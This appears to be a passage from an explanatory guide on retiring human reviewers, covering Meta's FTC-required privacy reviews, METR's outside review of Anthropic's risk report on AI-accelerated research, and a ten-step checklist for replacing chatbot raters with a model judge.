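Meta's privacy reviews also help it meet its obligations to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC has supervised how Meta handles personal data since a 2012 agreement, and current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that the reviews are required as a result. A stricter order, which followed a $5 billion settlement in 2019, requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product before introducing it and to document its decisions.

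The FTC therefore belongs in the duty register as a dependant, even though its staff may never read most of the reviews. A company in this position should work out exactly what the regulator depends on and whether the new process still provides it.

| What the regulator relies on | Question to settle before the reviewers leave |
|---|---|
| A review before each launch | Does an instant decision based on a questionnaire count as a review? |
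| A record of the decision | Does the record give reasons, or only the answers and the result? |
| Somebody who can explain it | Who will be able to say in two years why the company approved this feature? |
| A check on the product team | Who besides the team confirms that it has met the requirements? |

Software may serve a regulator better than human reviewers in some respects. It can apply a new requirement to every product on the same day and keep a complete record, which a reviewer with 40 cases waiting may not do. But it can't answer for a decision. If the only person who understood why a feature was acceptable has left, the company may be unable to explain the decision even with a complete record.

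The answers can also vary by subject and country. The FTC's order covers privacy, so a company might have more freedom to end a review of misleading content than a review of personal data. Meta's internal announcement said that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union. The same feature could go through different reviews in Dublin and California, so the register should record which law or promise each review fulfils.

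Where the rules are unclear, the company should ask the regulator while the reviewers are still employed. If it waits until they have gone and the regulator then objects, it will have to recruit a new team while launches are on hold.

### METR's reading of a risk report

Some reviewers of AI companies work outside them. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI models and reviews what their developers publish about risk. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration",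 as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how this report differed from a private version that METR had also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

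The public sentence would have passed a check for factual errors, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR noticed that it would give ordinary readers the wrong impression, a fault that, like the one OpenAI's testers found, no test had been written to catch.

A language model could compare the two versions of the report in minutes, but METR's contribution also depended on its access and independence. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, controlled its own conclusions, and could disagree publicly. It accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. If Anthropic had run the comparison itself, with a model or its own employees, it would have decided whether to share the result outside the company.

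An outside review can also improve the document itself. METR (2026) found that the text of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

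The true rate of acceleration is also uncertain. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's caution that 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising either. The review is therefore stronger evidence that the public wording was misleading than of exactly how fast Anthropic was moving.

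### A checklist for retiring raters

Suppose an AI company wants a model judge to replace the raters who score its chatbot's answers. It could proceed in this order:

1. Before announcing the plan, list everyone who uses the raters' scores and comments. Include the engineers who test the judge on them, and any customer or regulator who has heard that people check the answers.
2. Settle the raters' future, then ask them about particular answers that bothered them but did not fit the scoring form.
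3. Find out whether any law, order or contract calls for a person's judgement, and put unclear cases to the regulator.
4. Before the test, have somebody who gains nothing from the savings decide how many bad answers the judge may miss.
5. Run the judge and the raters in parallel on the same random sample of answers, and report all four outcomes, not just the agreement rate.
6. Plant some faults that the scoring instructions do not mention, such as answers that flatter the user, and see who reports them.
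7. Give each of the raters' other duties an owner. Decide who can delay a release because a model feels wrong, and require a written reason from anyone who overrules them.
8. Start with subjects where a wrong score would do little harm. Leave medical and personal advice until last.
9. Keep enough raters in practice to label new samples, and to take back a subject if the judge's misses exceed the agreed figure.
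10. Let an outsider compare the internal results with what the company publishes about them, and publish any disagreement.
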